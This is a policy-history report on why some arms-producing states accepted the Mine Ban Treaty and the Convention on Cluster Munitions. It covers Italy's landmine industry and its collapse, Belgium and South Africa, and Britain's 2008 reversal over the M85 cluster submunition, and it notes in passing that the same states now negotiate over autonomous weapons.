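# Why arms-producing states sometimes support weapons bans, and what that predicts for autonomous weapons

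## The two bans and the states that made the weapons

Most of the world's governments have joined treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, bans the landmines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans most weapons that scatter small explosive charges over an area. Some of the governments that joined had domestic firms making the weapons and armies holding large stocks of them, and they agreed to end production and destroy the stocks. Other producers, including the United States, Russia and China, joined neither treaty.

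France gave up a cluster munition that it made itself, although one might expect states to give up most readily the weapons they do not have. Giat Industries of Versailles made the F.1 artillery shell, nicknamed the Ogre. It carried 63 submunitions, the small charges that a cluster munition releases, and spread them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, roughly one and a half to two and a half football pitches. The submunitions had a self-destruct mechanism, a type of safeguard that manufacturers offered in response to complaints about duds. France still withdrew the shell when it signed the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, and promised to destroy its stock, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the negotiations. Why a government does this, and what it asks for in return, matters again because many of the same states are now negotiating over autonomous weapons,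 which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

### What the weapons do after a war

An anti-personnel mine is an explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Soldiers bury these mines or scatter them on the surface, usually in large numbers, to slow an enemy or close off ground. The ban covers mines that the victim sets off and excludes charges that a soldier fires by remote command. It also excludes anti-vehicle mines, which are meant for tanks and need a much heavier load to detonate. *Landminen im Faktencheck*, a German fact sheet from Handicap International, an aid group that works with mine survivors, points out that anti-vehicle mines hit civilian vehicles too.

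A mine explodes no matter who steps on it, and it stays live after the armies have left. Heavy rain can move mines, so even people who know the safe paths get hurt. Nobody can farm or build on mined land. The harm can also grow after the fighting stops. In Syria, civilians returned in large numbers after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, and casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

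A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens and releases dozens or hundreds of submunitions. It endangers civilians during the attack because it covers a wide area, and afterwards because many submunitions fail to explode on impact. These duds can kill and injure for years, according to DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation that clears them. They are in effect landmines that nobody planned or mapped. Farmers and children in Laos still die from submunitions that fell more than 50 years ago.

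Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84% of them civilians, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by a British demining charity. That total covers much more than factory-made anti-personnel mines. In 2024, manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of 6,279 casualties and improvised mines caused 2,077, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Armed groups make many of the improvised mines, and a treaty among governments has little direct influence over these groups. Cluster munitions caused 1,063 casualties in 2025, 946 in attacks and 117 from remnants. Ukraine alone recorded 927.

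### Bans, restrictions and carve-outs

An arms-producing state has firms or state factories on its territory that make the weapon in question, or that made it when governments negotiated the ban. This report therefore counts France as a producer of cluster munitions when it explains France's choice in 2008, though France makes none today.

A humanitarian ban is a treaty that outlaws a whole class of weapon because of the harm it does to people, and that covers production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. ICBL-CMC, the joint body of the two campaigns behind the mine and cluster munition treaties, counts five such treaties, with the other three covering biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The breadth matters to producers because a ban on use alone would let them keep making and exporting the weapons.

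A restriction leaves the weapon lawful but limits how, where or in what form armies may use it. For example, the mines protocol that governments agreed in 1996, the year before the Mine Ban Treaty, allowed armies to keep laying anti-personnel mines. Metal detectors had to be able to find the mines, and those outside fenced and monitored areas had to destroy or disable themselves after a set time.

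A carve-out is a definition, exception or clause that keeps a particular weapon or activity outside a ban. The Mine Ban Treaty's definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines, and a separate exception lets members keep some anti-personnel mines for training and research. As of 2025, 62 members were doing so, and Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000. The 2008 treaty also has a carve-out for certain advanced anti-vehicle weapons.

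### Leaving the consensus forum

Rules of this kind are usually negotiated in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty with 128 parties. The treaty sets general terms, and separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. This rule helps keep the military powers in the negotiations, because nobody can outvote them, but it also lets a state with a large stake in a weapon limit the outcome to what it will accept. The talks on autonomous weapons run under the same rule.

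In 1996 the CCW restricted mines but did not ban them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups, wanted a complete prohibition. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa to discuss strategy, and closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on an account by Canada's Library of Parliament, attributes the approach to a partnership with civil society, a coalition of small and middle powers that already agreed with one another, and a deliberate decision to bypass the UN's consensus process. Delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, which gave the process its name.

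The Oslo process on cluster munitions began in a similar way a decade later. Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah left large numbers of unexploded submunitions in southern Lebanon. At the CCW's review conference that November, governments could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited interested states to Oslo, where in February 2007 they committed to a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and much of the bargaining concerned which cluster munitions fell under that phrase. Delegates adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008, while CCW talks on the same weapon continued.

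Borrie gives some of the credit to research funded by Norway and other governments, which he thinks changed how diplomats discussed the weapon. He is well placed to judge because he followed a decade of CCW talks from the inside, but he is hardly detached, since he discloses that Norway also funded his book.

Outside the CCW, a lone objector could slow the negotiations but not stop them, because the rules at the final conferences in Oslo in 1997 and Dublin in 2008 allowed a two-thirds vote if delegates could not agree. Leaving the CCW also changed who took part. Most participating governments wanted a ban or had accepted that one was likely, and many that opposed it stayed away or only observed. The resulting treaties are stricter than anything the CCW had achieved on these weapons, but they bind only the states that join.

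### Duties and membership

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not develop, make, buy, store, transfer or use anti-personnel mines, even in wartime, and they cannot attach reservations when they join. The cluster munition treaty is equally broad, and Common Dreams (2010), a news item from the year it took effect, reports that it requires members to assist victims. The cluster munition treaty gives members twice as long as the Mine Ban Treaty does to destroy their stocks.

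| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 |
| Opening for signature | 3 December 1997 | December 2008 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
| Time to destroy stocks | 4 years | 8 years |
| Time to clear land | 10 years | 10 years |
| Members in 2026 | 162 | 112, plus 12 signatories yet to ratify |
| Destruction so far | more than 55 million mines, by 94 states | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million submunitions, by 42 states |

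The destruction figures are the best evidence that members gave up something real, though some missed their deadlines. Greece was due to finish destroying its stockpiled mines by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but both still had stocks in 2025. Clearance has been even slower. Of the 32 members with land left to clear in 2025, 26 had been clearing it for 20 years or more.

The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members in late 2025. Lebanon has joined since, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition treaty.

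### Who made the weapons and who still does

The two campaigns publish yearly counts, the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor. Their researchers want both treaties to succeed. They rely on government disclosures and whatever other evidence turns up, so they may miss production in secretive states. No other count follows the same states each year in comparable detail.

About 36 states have made cluster munitions or kept the option open, and 17 of them have joined the treaty banning the weapons. UN News (2025), citing that year's Monitor, reports that 18 countries have stopped making them, and all but Argentina have joined the treaty. The Monitor's 2026 edition lists another 18 that still produce them or reserve the right to, one more than the year before, and none of these has joined. Humanity & Inclusion names them: the United States and Brazil in the Americas; Greece, Poland,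 Romania, Russia and Ukraine in Europe; Egypt, Iran, Israel and Turkey in and around the Middle East; and China, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Singapore and the two Koreas in the rest of Asia.

The second list of producers includes states that actively make the weapon, states that maintain the capacity to make it, and states that have not formally committed never to make it, according to Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). The Monitor's researchers found evidence of recent production in nine of the 18 states: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. They found no such evidence for Greece and Singapore, which are also on the list.

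Israel, one of the nine, announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but it has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense, as Mines Action Canada (2026) reports. The United States also appears to intend to start production again. There is no confirmed case of a treaty member producing, using or transferring cluster munitions after joining. This is some reason to treat joining the treaty as different from halting production, which a government can reverse when an order comes in, though a member can also leave the treaty.

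Mine producers were more willing to join. Earlier editions of the Landmine Monitor put the number of states that had ever made anti-personnel mines at more than 50. In 2025, ICBL-CMC listed 12 that still made them or had not renounced production: Cuba, Russia, Armenia, Iran, Pakistan, India, China, Myanmar, Vietnam, Singapore and the two Koreas. Roughly 40 had therefore stopped, and all but a handful of those joined the treaty at some point. Of the 12, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. Companies and individuals in Ukraine also appeared to be making anti-personnel mines while the country was still a member of the treaty, according to Ukrainian social media accounts.

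### Six possible conditions

Some producers of each weapon joined the treaty banning it and others did not. Some states also joined one treaty but not the other. Poland, for instance, joined the Mine Ban Treaty but never the cluster munition treaty. Six conditions might explain why one producer accepts a ban and another refuses. They are conjectures, and several can hold in the same country, which makes it hard to tell which ones influenced its decision.

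1. Low military worth. The armed forces have stopped relying on the weapon, or their commanders rate it poorly.
2. Small industrial cost. The firms that make it earn little from it, have few orders on their books, or can move the workers to something else.
3. A substitute that stays legal. The army can do the same job with a weapon outside the ban. The obvious candidate is the sensor-fuzed munition, a shell or bomb that releases a few submunitions, each of which looks for a single vehicle and fires at it.
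4. Protection by an ally. A stronger state has undertaken to help defend the country, so the loss of one weapon matters less to its security.
5. A forum without a veto. The negotiations take place where opponents cannot block the text, and a producer has to decide whether to join a treaty that will exist with or without it.
6. Pressure from parliament and campaigners. Legislators, non-governmental groups and the press make it costly for a government to go on defending the weapon, sometimes by passing a national ban before there is an international one.

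## Italy gives up landmine production

Sales figures suggest that Italy had little landmine trade left to lose when it joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Most of the trade had collapsed by 1987, six years before the government stopped exports of anti-personnel mines. *Destroying land mines is daunting task in Italy* (2000), a report in the American newspaper Deseret News, lists Italy as one of the world's three leading landmine makers until 1992, with China and the former Soviet Union. Parliament outlawed anti-personnel mines in October 1997, and five weeks later the foreign minister, Lamberto Dini, signed the treaty in Ottawa. Because the trade had already collapsed, Italy's decision is probably weak evidence that states with strong arms industries will accept a ban.

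### Three small companies and one large customer

In 1969, businessmen close to the defence ministry founded Valsella near Brescia, in northern Italy. Former Valsella employees set up Tecnovar in Bari in 1971 and Misar, also near Brescia, in 1977. Many of the mines the three companies sold were cheap, mostly plastic and hard to detect. Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia*, the regional chapter of the first Landmine Monitor (1999), gives the most complete account of the companies.

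The Italian army bought too few mines to support three manufacturers. Tecnovar sold it 1.42 million in the 1970s, but the last of those contracts was from 1977. It then supplied parts and know-how for 1.24 million mines that an Egyptian state factory assembled between 1979 and 1993. Misar licensed its designs to factories in Spain, Portugal and Greece. Valsella sold to Morocco, Gabon and especially Iraq, which went to war with Iran in September 1980.

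The war made Valsella rich for about three years. Its turnover rose from 10 billion lire in 1981 to 106 billion in 1983, roughly $65 million at 1998 exchange rates, and it made a profit of almost 18 billion. These figures come from *"Il successore". Un commento storico-critico* (Tombola 2017), an essay on a documentary about Tecnovar's last owner. Human Rights Watch reports nearly the same series as profits, but that cannot be right because Valsella's total sales to Iraq in 1982 were only 79.5 billion lire.

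The table below adds up the sales that Human Rights Watch lists, including mines that reached Iraq through Singapore. Some sales have no recorded price, and the list mixes anti-tank with anti-personnel mines, so the totals are rough.

| Years | Recorded mine exports, billion lire | Share going to Iraq, billion lire |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–81 | 29.4 | 15.2 |
| 1982–83 | 156.0 | 152.6 |
| 1984–86 | 33.9 | 21.9 |
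| 1987–91 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1992 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 1993–94 | 0.9 | 0 |

Iraq accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Other Italian arms makers also relied on the Middle East and North Africa, which made up 67% of Italy's arms export sales from 1980, according to the CIA's *Italian Defense Industries*.

The business employed few people. Valsella had about 50 workers in the late 1970s and around 70 at its height, according to Angelo Faccinetto's article on the factories, which ran beside Quaresima (1999), *Mai più mine anti-uomo*, in the newspaper l'Unità. Tombola puts the most any one Brescia firm employed at 150 to 160, so Valsella and Misar together would never have employed more than about 320.

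### The collapse before the ban

Political pressure led Italy to restrict sales to Iraq, and the last export licence expired in January 1984. Valsella got round the restrictions by shipping mine parts to Singapore, where a partner company assembled them with Swedish explosives and sent the mines on. Fiat gained control of Valsella and Misar, also in 1984. According to Tombola, Fiat hoped military profits would offset its losses on cars, but its name drew press and opposition attention to a trade that had gone on quietly until then.

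A Swedish customs investigation leaked in Italy in 1987, and that summer police arrested Valsella's whole board. Parliament responded to the affair with Law 185 of 1990, which put arms exports under much stricter control. In 1991, three years after the war between Iran and Iraq ended, the managers admitted irregularities in a plea bargain, though the Supreme Court later cleared them of illegal arms trading. Other arms makers were in trouble too. *Italy* (Macintosh, 1989), a doctoral thesis on the country's arms trade, describes a sharp fall in business in the late 1980s that led industrialists to consider converting to civilian work.

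Human Rights Watch counts the international campaign against mines among the causes of the companies' decline. The timing doesn't fit very well, because the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) was formed only in October 1992. The campaign may have mattered more in preventing a recovery. In 1992 Valsella sold Saudi Arabia 13.8 billion lire's worth of mines, its largest recorded sale since 1983, which suggests that the Gulf market could have come back.

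### From an export stop to a national ban

In November 1993 the government stopped licensing exports of anti-personnel mines. In August 1994 the Senate passed a motion committing the government to a moratorium on sales, and the government adopted one that also covered production.

Campaigners also targeted the companies directly. People mailed Vito Alfieri Fontana, Tecnovar's owner, hundreds of protest postcards and dozens of single shoes, a reminder of what mines do to legs. In April 1993 he accepted a bishop's invitation to a tense public meeting on the arms trade. Fontana has described his decision to stop making mines as a crisis of conscience. Tombola does not deny that, but he also points to the company's finances. In November 1992 managers from Valsella, a rival company, visited Egypt to see whether they could take over Tecnovar's business there, because they thought Tecnovar was finished.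 By 1994 Tecnovar was losing money and had put its entire workforce on state-supported layoff.

The army now had less reason to defend landmines. It had planned to mine the mountain passes on the north-eastern border against a Warsaw Pact invasion, and that threat had gone. Italian soldiers, however, still used anti-personnel mines on peacekeeping missions until 1996.

Members of parliament introduced seven bills on mines in 1995 and 1996, but the government moved more slowly. After the CCW failed to agree on a ban in May 1996, Dini told the UN General Assembly that Italy would give up producing, trading and stockpiling the mines. The pledge did not cover use. He still wanted negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN body in Geneva that also works by consensus, and in January 1997 he warned against a treaty that would leave out the most important countries. Within months the Geneva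 talks were clearly making no progress, and on 13 June Italy renounced use as well. The forum without a veto therefore seems to have mattered for Italy's last step, though not for the export stop or the moratorium, which came earlier.

Parliament passed the ban, Law 374, on 29 October 1997. Camera dei Deputati's *Norme per la messa al bando delle mine antipersona* (1997), the bill as the lower house printed it, sets out the terms:

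- It bans research, manufacture, sale, import, export and possession, and it bars owners of mine patents from using or selling them.
- Offenders face three to twelve years in prison and a fine of 500 million to 1 billion lire.
- Companies had 120 days to declare their mines to the police and another 90 to hand them over.

The Senate's defence committee removed a provision that would have created a parliamentary committee with the power to inspect factories and stores. Many deputies abstained in the final vote because they thought the Senate had weakened the law.

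### What happened to the factories

By then, mines were only a small part of Valsella's business. Military work made up less than 7% of its sales in 1995, and the company lost 16 billion lire over the next two years. It tried to win orders for anti-tank mines and mine-scattering systems, with little success.

In 1997 the company's owners looked for a buyer. They were willing to end all military production, but only if they could first sell some patents. An Austrian company wanted the patent for an anti-tank mine that was easy to turn into an anti-personnel mine, and a Spanish company wanted a system for scattering mines. The union refused to accept these sales, and the workers backed it at a tense assembly, although they risked losing their jobs permanently. Faccinetto reports that the owners then gave way. The sale agreement set up a joint ethics committee to hand the remaining weapons to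 the defence ministry and destroy the moulds and drawings. The new owner planned to assemble electric and methane cars in the plant and keep the remaining workers.

Tecnovar closed in 1998. Fontana opened a smaller factory that made coffee machines, and he later spent years clearing mines in Bosnia. Misar's naval mines, which the treaty does not cover, were still in production in 1999. Its landmine business went to an explosives company near Brescia that worked mostly for civilian customers.

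Destroying the stocks took longer. In 2000, workers at an army plant near Spoleto, which still made hand grenades, dismantled 12,000 mines a day. Italy reported in 2002 that it had finished, after destroying 7,112,811 mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official site.

### Whether anyone paid the industry to give in

There is little evidence that the state bought the industry's consent. The Lombardy region gave Valsella 790 million lire to convert to civilian production, less than 1% of the company's 1983 turnover. Valsella proposed to develop artificial barriers and gas generators but carried out neither project, and the region had to sue to get its money back.

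Parliament considered doing more. Camera dei Deputati's *Norme per la messa al bando delle mine antipersona* (1996), an early version of the ban, would have set aside 5 billion lire to help the companies convert and 2 billion for their workers' pay and jobs. Its sponsors suggested that the firms' technology would suit air bags and seat belts. Nearly all of that year's bills had similar clauses, but these had become redundant by the time a committee merged the bills, according to *The Italian Law for the Ban of Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1998), a legal commentary. The law as passed gave the firms and their workers nothing, though it provided 20 billion lire over two years for destroying stocks. Valsella put the cost of counting, handing over and destroying its own mines at 12 billion.

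Italy's landmine industry had arguably collapsed before parliament banned landmines, partly because of the state's own actions. Export controls and the arrests of 1987 caused much of the decline, years before anyone proposed a treaty, and the loss of the Iraqi market caused the rest. The moratorium and the law then prevented a revival. The workers' vote also kept at least two designs from going abroad.

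Patents for other designs had already gone abroad. Tecnovar's went to Egypt and Singapore, and Misar's went to Spain and Greece, where licensees passed them on. Neither Egypt nor Singapore joined the treaty, and Singapore has still not renounced production.

### What the treaty let producers keep

Article 2 of the Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill. Because the definition depends on what the mine is designed to be set off by, anti-vehicle mines and command-fired charges fall outside the ban. The treaty allows the Claymore, a mine that throws steel balls in one direction, when a soldier fires it but not when it is attached to a tripwire.

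Anti-handling devices were harder to classify. They set off an anti-vehicle mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it, so a person can trigger the mine. Under the treaty, however, anti-vehicle mines with these devices "are not considered anti-personnel mines as a result of being so equipped". This exemption covers only devices that respond to tampering or other intentional disturbance. Campaigners infer that an anti-vehicle mine is illegal if a person can set it off by accident, for example by brushing against a sensitive fuse, but some governments reject that reading.

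A manufacturer could therefore keep making anti-vehicle mines, the devices that protect them, and command-fired charges, and could sell them to treaty members. Armies can use these weapons for some of the same purposes as the banned mines, but the exemption helps a company only if it has customers for them.

Anti-tank mines, the legal substitute, were worth very little in Italy. Valsella found few buyers for them, and the national law was stricter than the treaty, covering devices that could be adapted to explode on contact with a person as well as those designed to do so. Achille Occhetto, who chaired the lower house's foreign affairs committee, said when he presented the law at the Ottawa conference that it also covered any anti-tank mine that could readily be converted to go off "under the weight of a child". The legal substitute therefore does not explain why Italy accepted the ban.

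The Italian government's ratification bill of June 1998 exempted NATO bases in Italy, where foreign forces might be storing mines. Negotiations over the bill helped delay ratification until April 1999. The amended text left foreign forces under their existing international agreements and let NATO forces keep control of their mines until Italy's deadline for destruction. Staff officers told Human Rights Watch researchers that Italy would not press its allies on the subject.

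### Belgium and South Africa

Belgium passed the first national ban on 9 March 1995, when there was no treaty to join and governments were still discussing mines only in the CCW, so a forum without a veto cannot have been necessary for its decision. Belgium otherwise resembled Italy in that it was in NATO, its parliament took the lead, and its main mine manufacturer, PRB, had gone out of business around 1990.

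South Africa, which had bought mines from Valsella in the apartheid years despite an international embargo, announced its own ban in February 1997. No ally had promised to defend it, so a state did not need an alliance to give up mines either. But its wars in Namibia and Angola were over and no neighbour was likely to invade, so its army had little use for minefields. The state also owned the arms industry, so there were no private owners to resist, and part of that industry had already begun to earn money from clearing mines. The ban's cost to the factories that made mines is less clear, so South Africa is better evidence for low military value as a reason to accept a ban than for low industrial cost.

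## Britain changes sides on cluster munitions

Britain gave up a weapon that its artillery had fired in war only five years before, whereas Italy had nearly stopped selling the product it banned and South Africa's army hardly needed the one it gave up. In Iraq in 2003, British gunners fired 2,098 cluster shells, most of them around Basra, which released 102,802 M85 submunitions. When the Oslo process began in 2007, Britain tried to exempt the M85 from the ban. It held that position for more than a year, then abandoned it within about ten days in May 2008.

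### What Britain wanted to keep

Britain negotiated alongside some fifteen governments known as the Like-minded, many of them American allies that had cluster munitions. The group accepted a ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians but argued that well-made ones did not cause such harm. Britain circulated draft wording that would have banned only cluster munitions whose submunitions had no self-destruct device.

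That line fitted Britain's own stocks. Britain was willing to scrap two older types that lacked such a device, and it wanted to keep two others. One was the M85, designed by Israel Military Industries. Britain produced the shell that carried it, the L20A1, under licence from that company. The other was the CRV7, a rocket that attack helicopters fire from pods, in the version that releases M73 submunitions. Britain also wanted a transition period in which members could go on using banned weapons, and an assurance that its forces could keep fighting alongside the United States, which stayed out of the talks.

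### The M85's failure rate

The M85 was the best example defenders of cluster munitions had. Its maker and several of the states that owned it said fewer than 1% of M85s would fail to explode, and British commanders in Iraq assumed a failure rate of 0.74%.

A timed fuze opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the M85 submunitions out of the back, still spinning. A ribbon unfurls from each one and turns it nose down. The spin moves a slide inside its fuze, which arms the submunition and lights a slow-burning delay. A striker should set off the explosive on impact. If it doesn't, the delay should do so about 15 seconds after it is lit, usually five to seven seconds after landing.

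The back-up depends on the same steps as the main fuze. If a neighbouring submunition dents the fuze on the way out of the shell, or the ribbon tears off, the slide may never move across, and neither mechanism can work. They also share a detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) counted at least 20 possible causes of failure that can arise before either mechanism is ready.

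Tests had largely hidden this weakness. In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 M85s onto flat, hard gravel and counted 104 duds, or 1.11%. The self-destruct device caused only 26 of the explosions, so without it the failure rate would have been just 1.38%. The low rate was mostly due to the ordinary impact fuze, which works well on hard ground. On soft soil or in thick vegetation, far more of the M85s would have depended on the device, which had failed in nine of the 35 cases where it was needed. At an expert meeting in April 2007, someone asked Ove Dullum, the Norwegian defence scientist among the study's three authors, why nobody tested in more realistic conditions. According to Borrie, he replied that doing so regularly would give Norway a big unexploded ordnance problem.

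Britain's own estimate of the failure rate had already risen. A 2005 trial in Norway produced a rate of 2.3%, which the defence ministry combined with the 0.74% from its acceptance tests to report 1.9% overall.

Southern Lebanon offered the first good chance to measure how the M85 performed in combat. Israel fired it there in 2006, along with far larger numbers of older American submunitions. Israel had not released its firing records when King and colleagues did their research, so they estimated how many M85s had landed by counting shell remains. Each shell held 49 M85s and left behind an empty casing and a separate base part. A specially trained team from Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation, searched the surface and the soil beneath it for duds. The researchers added duds that Lebanese soldiers had already removed and whose original positions could be established.

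| Site in southern Lebanon | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The sample is small, with 42 duds from at most 392 submunitions, and it leans towards high dud rates. The UN's clearance centre learned of a site only when someone had found unexploded munitions there, so the study could not include a strike in which every M85 exploded. The researchers confirmed the M85 at 19 sites, examined six closely and established a firm dud rate at three. At a different site, another clearance group estimated a rate of only 1.5% to 3%, though it expected a fuller search to find more duds.

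The bias does not look large enough to make the claimed dud rate of under 1% plausible. At 1%, the three shells at CBU 805 would have left one or two duds, but the searchers found 17. Other choices by the researchers lowered the estimate. They excluded shells that failed to open properly, and at CBU 601 Alpha three such shells had left 43 duds among 147 submunitions. At CBU 804 they assumed four shells although the evidence suggested three, which would put the rate at almost 13%. Less systematic evidence from Iraq also suggests a rate above 1%. Knut Furunes, a bomb disposal expert in a Norwegian unit under British command, remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%.

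The study came from people with a stake in the argument. Norway paid for it, and co-author Grethe Østern helped lead the Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaigners' international network. But co-author Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and the study included the counts from each site in enough detail for others to check. It also argued against judging cluster munitions by percentage failure rates at all. Israel fired roughly four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, so even a true failure rate of 1% would have left about 40,000 duds.

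Borrie thinks the study may have had a greater immediate effect than any other in the Oslo process. Presented at the Vienna conference in December 2007, it made a strong impression, especially on delegates from developing countries. But the British delegation was still defending self-destruct devices in Wellington two months later.

### How Britain gave way

On 30 January 2008, campaigners and members of parliament met three ministers over breakfast at the Foreign Office. The defence secretary, Des Browne, insisted that the army needed the M85, but Borrie reports that it became obvious during the meeting that the government wanted to join the eventual treaty. In mid-May, the government's position on the M85 and the M73 was still unclear.

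The Dublin conference opened on 19 May. That morning *The Times* printed a letter in which several retired generals, among them Michael Rose and Rupert Smith, urged the government to give up its remaining cluster munitions. Two days later a spokesperson for the prime minister, Gordon Brown, said Brown had told the negotiators to work intensively for a ban on cluster bombs that cause unacceptable harm. Brown had also asked the defence ministry to make sure that the weapons Britain still held posed no risk to civilians, a standard the M85 could hardly meet after the Lebanon study.

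Britain stopped resisting on the evening of 27 May. Its delegation indicated that it had given up on a transition period, and it dropped its demand for wording that would expressly let members host foreign forces that kept cluster munitions. That night *The Guardian* reported that Britain was preparing to scrap all its cluster munitions, and the next day Brown announced that he had instructed the delegation to support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in British service. Delegates adopted the treaty on 30 May.

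Britain did win some points of detail. It feared that a rule on small bombs released from aircraft dispensers might ban the whole CRV7 system, which also fires other kinds of rocket, so the drafters excluded anything self-propelled from that rule. Britain had to give up the M73 but could keep the launcher. It also won a late exemption for air defence munitions, a demand that Borrie calls baffling.

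### Entrapment and enticement

In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), the political scientist Margarita Petrova credits the reversal to campaigners and small states. She explains it by the design of the talks, the use of Britain's own words against it, and the reward on offer for changing sides. Each part of her explanation can be checked against Borrie's history, which draws on more than 90 interviews.

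Norway and six other governments managed the Oslo process and prepared its texts. For the Vienna conference they drafted a definition that covered every munition that releases explosive submunitions, followed by blank lines for exceptions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the others to exempt it. The Cluster Munition Coalition had lobbied for this approach in October 2007, arguing that it would require defenders of such weapons to produce better evidence. The Like-minded saw the danger at once and complained repeatedly that the organisers were manipulating the procedure.

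In Dublin, Don MacKay of New Zealand, who chaired the talks on the definition, asked the sponsors of each exception to explain what their weapon would do to civilians. He insisted on open meetings, where campaigners could answer them, and often asked King for a technical opinion. Britain was also outnumbered on transition periods, which nearly 60 delegations spoke against. When Britain asked for further consultations, Venezuela replied that there was nothing left to discuss, and delegates applauded.

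Rhetorical entrapment happens when a government publicly commits itself to a principle and its critics then show that its policy violates that principle. Going back on the principle becomes more embarrassing than changing the policy, so the government can give way without having changed its mind about the weapon. Britain was open to this pressure because it claimed a leading international role on cluster munitions, and because Brown said in November 2007 that Britain aimed to ban those that caused unacceptable harm. After Vienna, campaigners could contrast his statement with the Lebanon figures. They could also put pressure on the government through the Arms Trade Treaty, a separate project to regulate weapons sales. Oxfam and other British groups were working closely with the government on the treaty, and Oxfam thought that Britain's conduct in the Oslo process could undermine its standing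 as a leader on it.

In Vienna, Britain, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands defended their better weapons by citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The Red Cross delegation rejected the argument on the spot, saying the phrase described the vast majority of existing cluster munitions and was never meant to decide which weapons should be exempt.

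In normative enticement, campaigners and friendly governments offer a reluctant state praise and a share of the credit for a new rule if it joins them. Shortly before the Dublin conference, the British campaign group Landmine Action and its partners commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 British adults. Almost 80% wanted the government to support a treaty, and half said they would be very disappointed if it did not adopt one. The campaigners told their political contacts that walking out would be a public relations disaster. Brown's office made its first announcement on 21 May. Within hours, Landmine Action and Oxfam declared that Britain had "at last come in from the cold", and in the same release asked it to give up the M85 and the M73. Brown's office was already claiming credit, pointing out in its statement that Britain had gone further than the other permanent members of the UN Security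 Council.

### Testing the explanation against others

Petrova and Borrie disagree about when Britain decided. Petrova places the decisive choice in December 2007, the month of the Vienna conference. Borrie thinks it more likely that the government chose in the first week in Dublin, around 21 May, partly because Britain dropped several stubborn objections together a few days later. This is an inference from Britain's behaviour, since the decision was made in private. Both may be partly right. Ministers could have settled during the winter that Britain would sign a treaty, and accepted only in May that signing would mean giving up the M85. The January breakfast fits that reading, since the government seemed keen to join while its defence secretary was still defending the weapon.

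The timing matters because Brown's Labour government was unpopular in May and dreading the Crewe and Nantwich by-election on the 22nd, when it lost a seat it had held by 7,000 votes. Brown had little good news, so he had reason to want a humanitarian success. This is still enticement, but the result depended heavily on his weakness at that moment. A more secure government might have found the same praise easier to refuse, though one case is not enough to tell whether it would have.

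Brown's intervention against the defence ministry is sometimes treated as an explanation in its own right. Browne had defended the M85 in January, and in May the prime minister ordered that it be abandoned. If the ministry had kept control of the policy, Britain might well have held out longer. But the intervention does not explain why Brown changed the policy, and his motives could have been exactly the ones Petrova describes. Evidence for either account therefore does not count against the other.

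Persuasion is a more serious rival explanation. *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012), a doctoral thesis that builds on the history, argues that the treaty came about because evidence and argument changed how policymakers saw the weapon. A government can be entrapped without changing its view. Persuasion seems to describe the uncommitted delegations in Vienna better, and the retired generals had plainly stopped believing in the M85's value, if they ever had. Britain's government looks more entrapped than persuaded. Its defence secretary had the Lebanon study for weeks and still wanted the weapon, and the policy changed only when the prime minister's office took an interest.

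British industry had little at stake. Britain made the M85, an Israeli design, under licence, and the British objections that Borrie records concern the army's needs, the American alliance and liability for past use, not jobs or orders. The small industrial stake probably made it easier to give up the M85, but it cannot explain the timing, because the production arrangements were much the same when Britain was still trying to keep the weapon.

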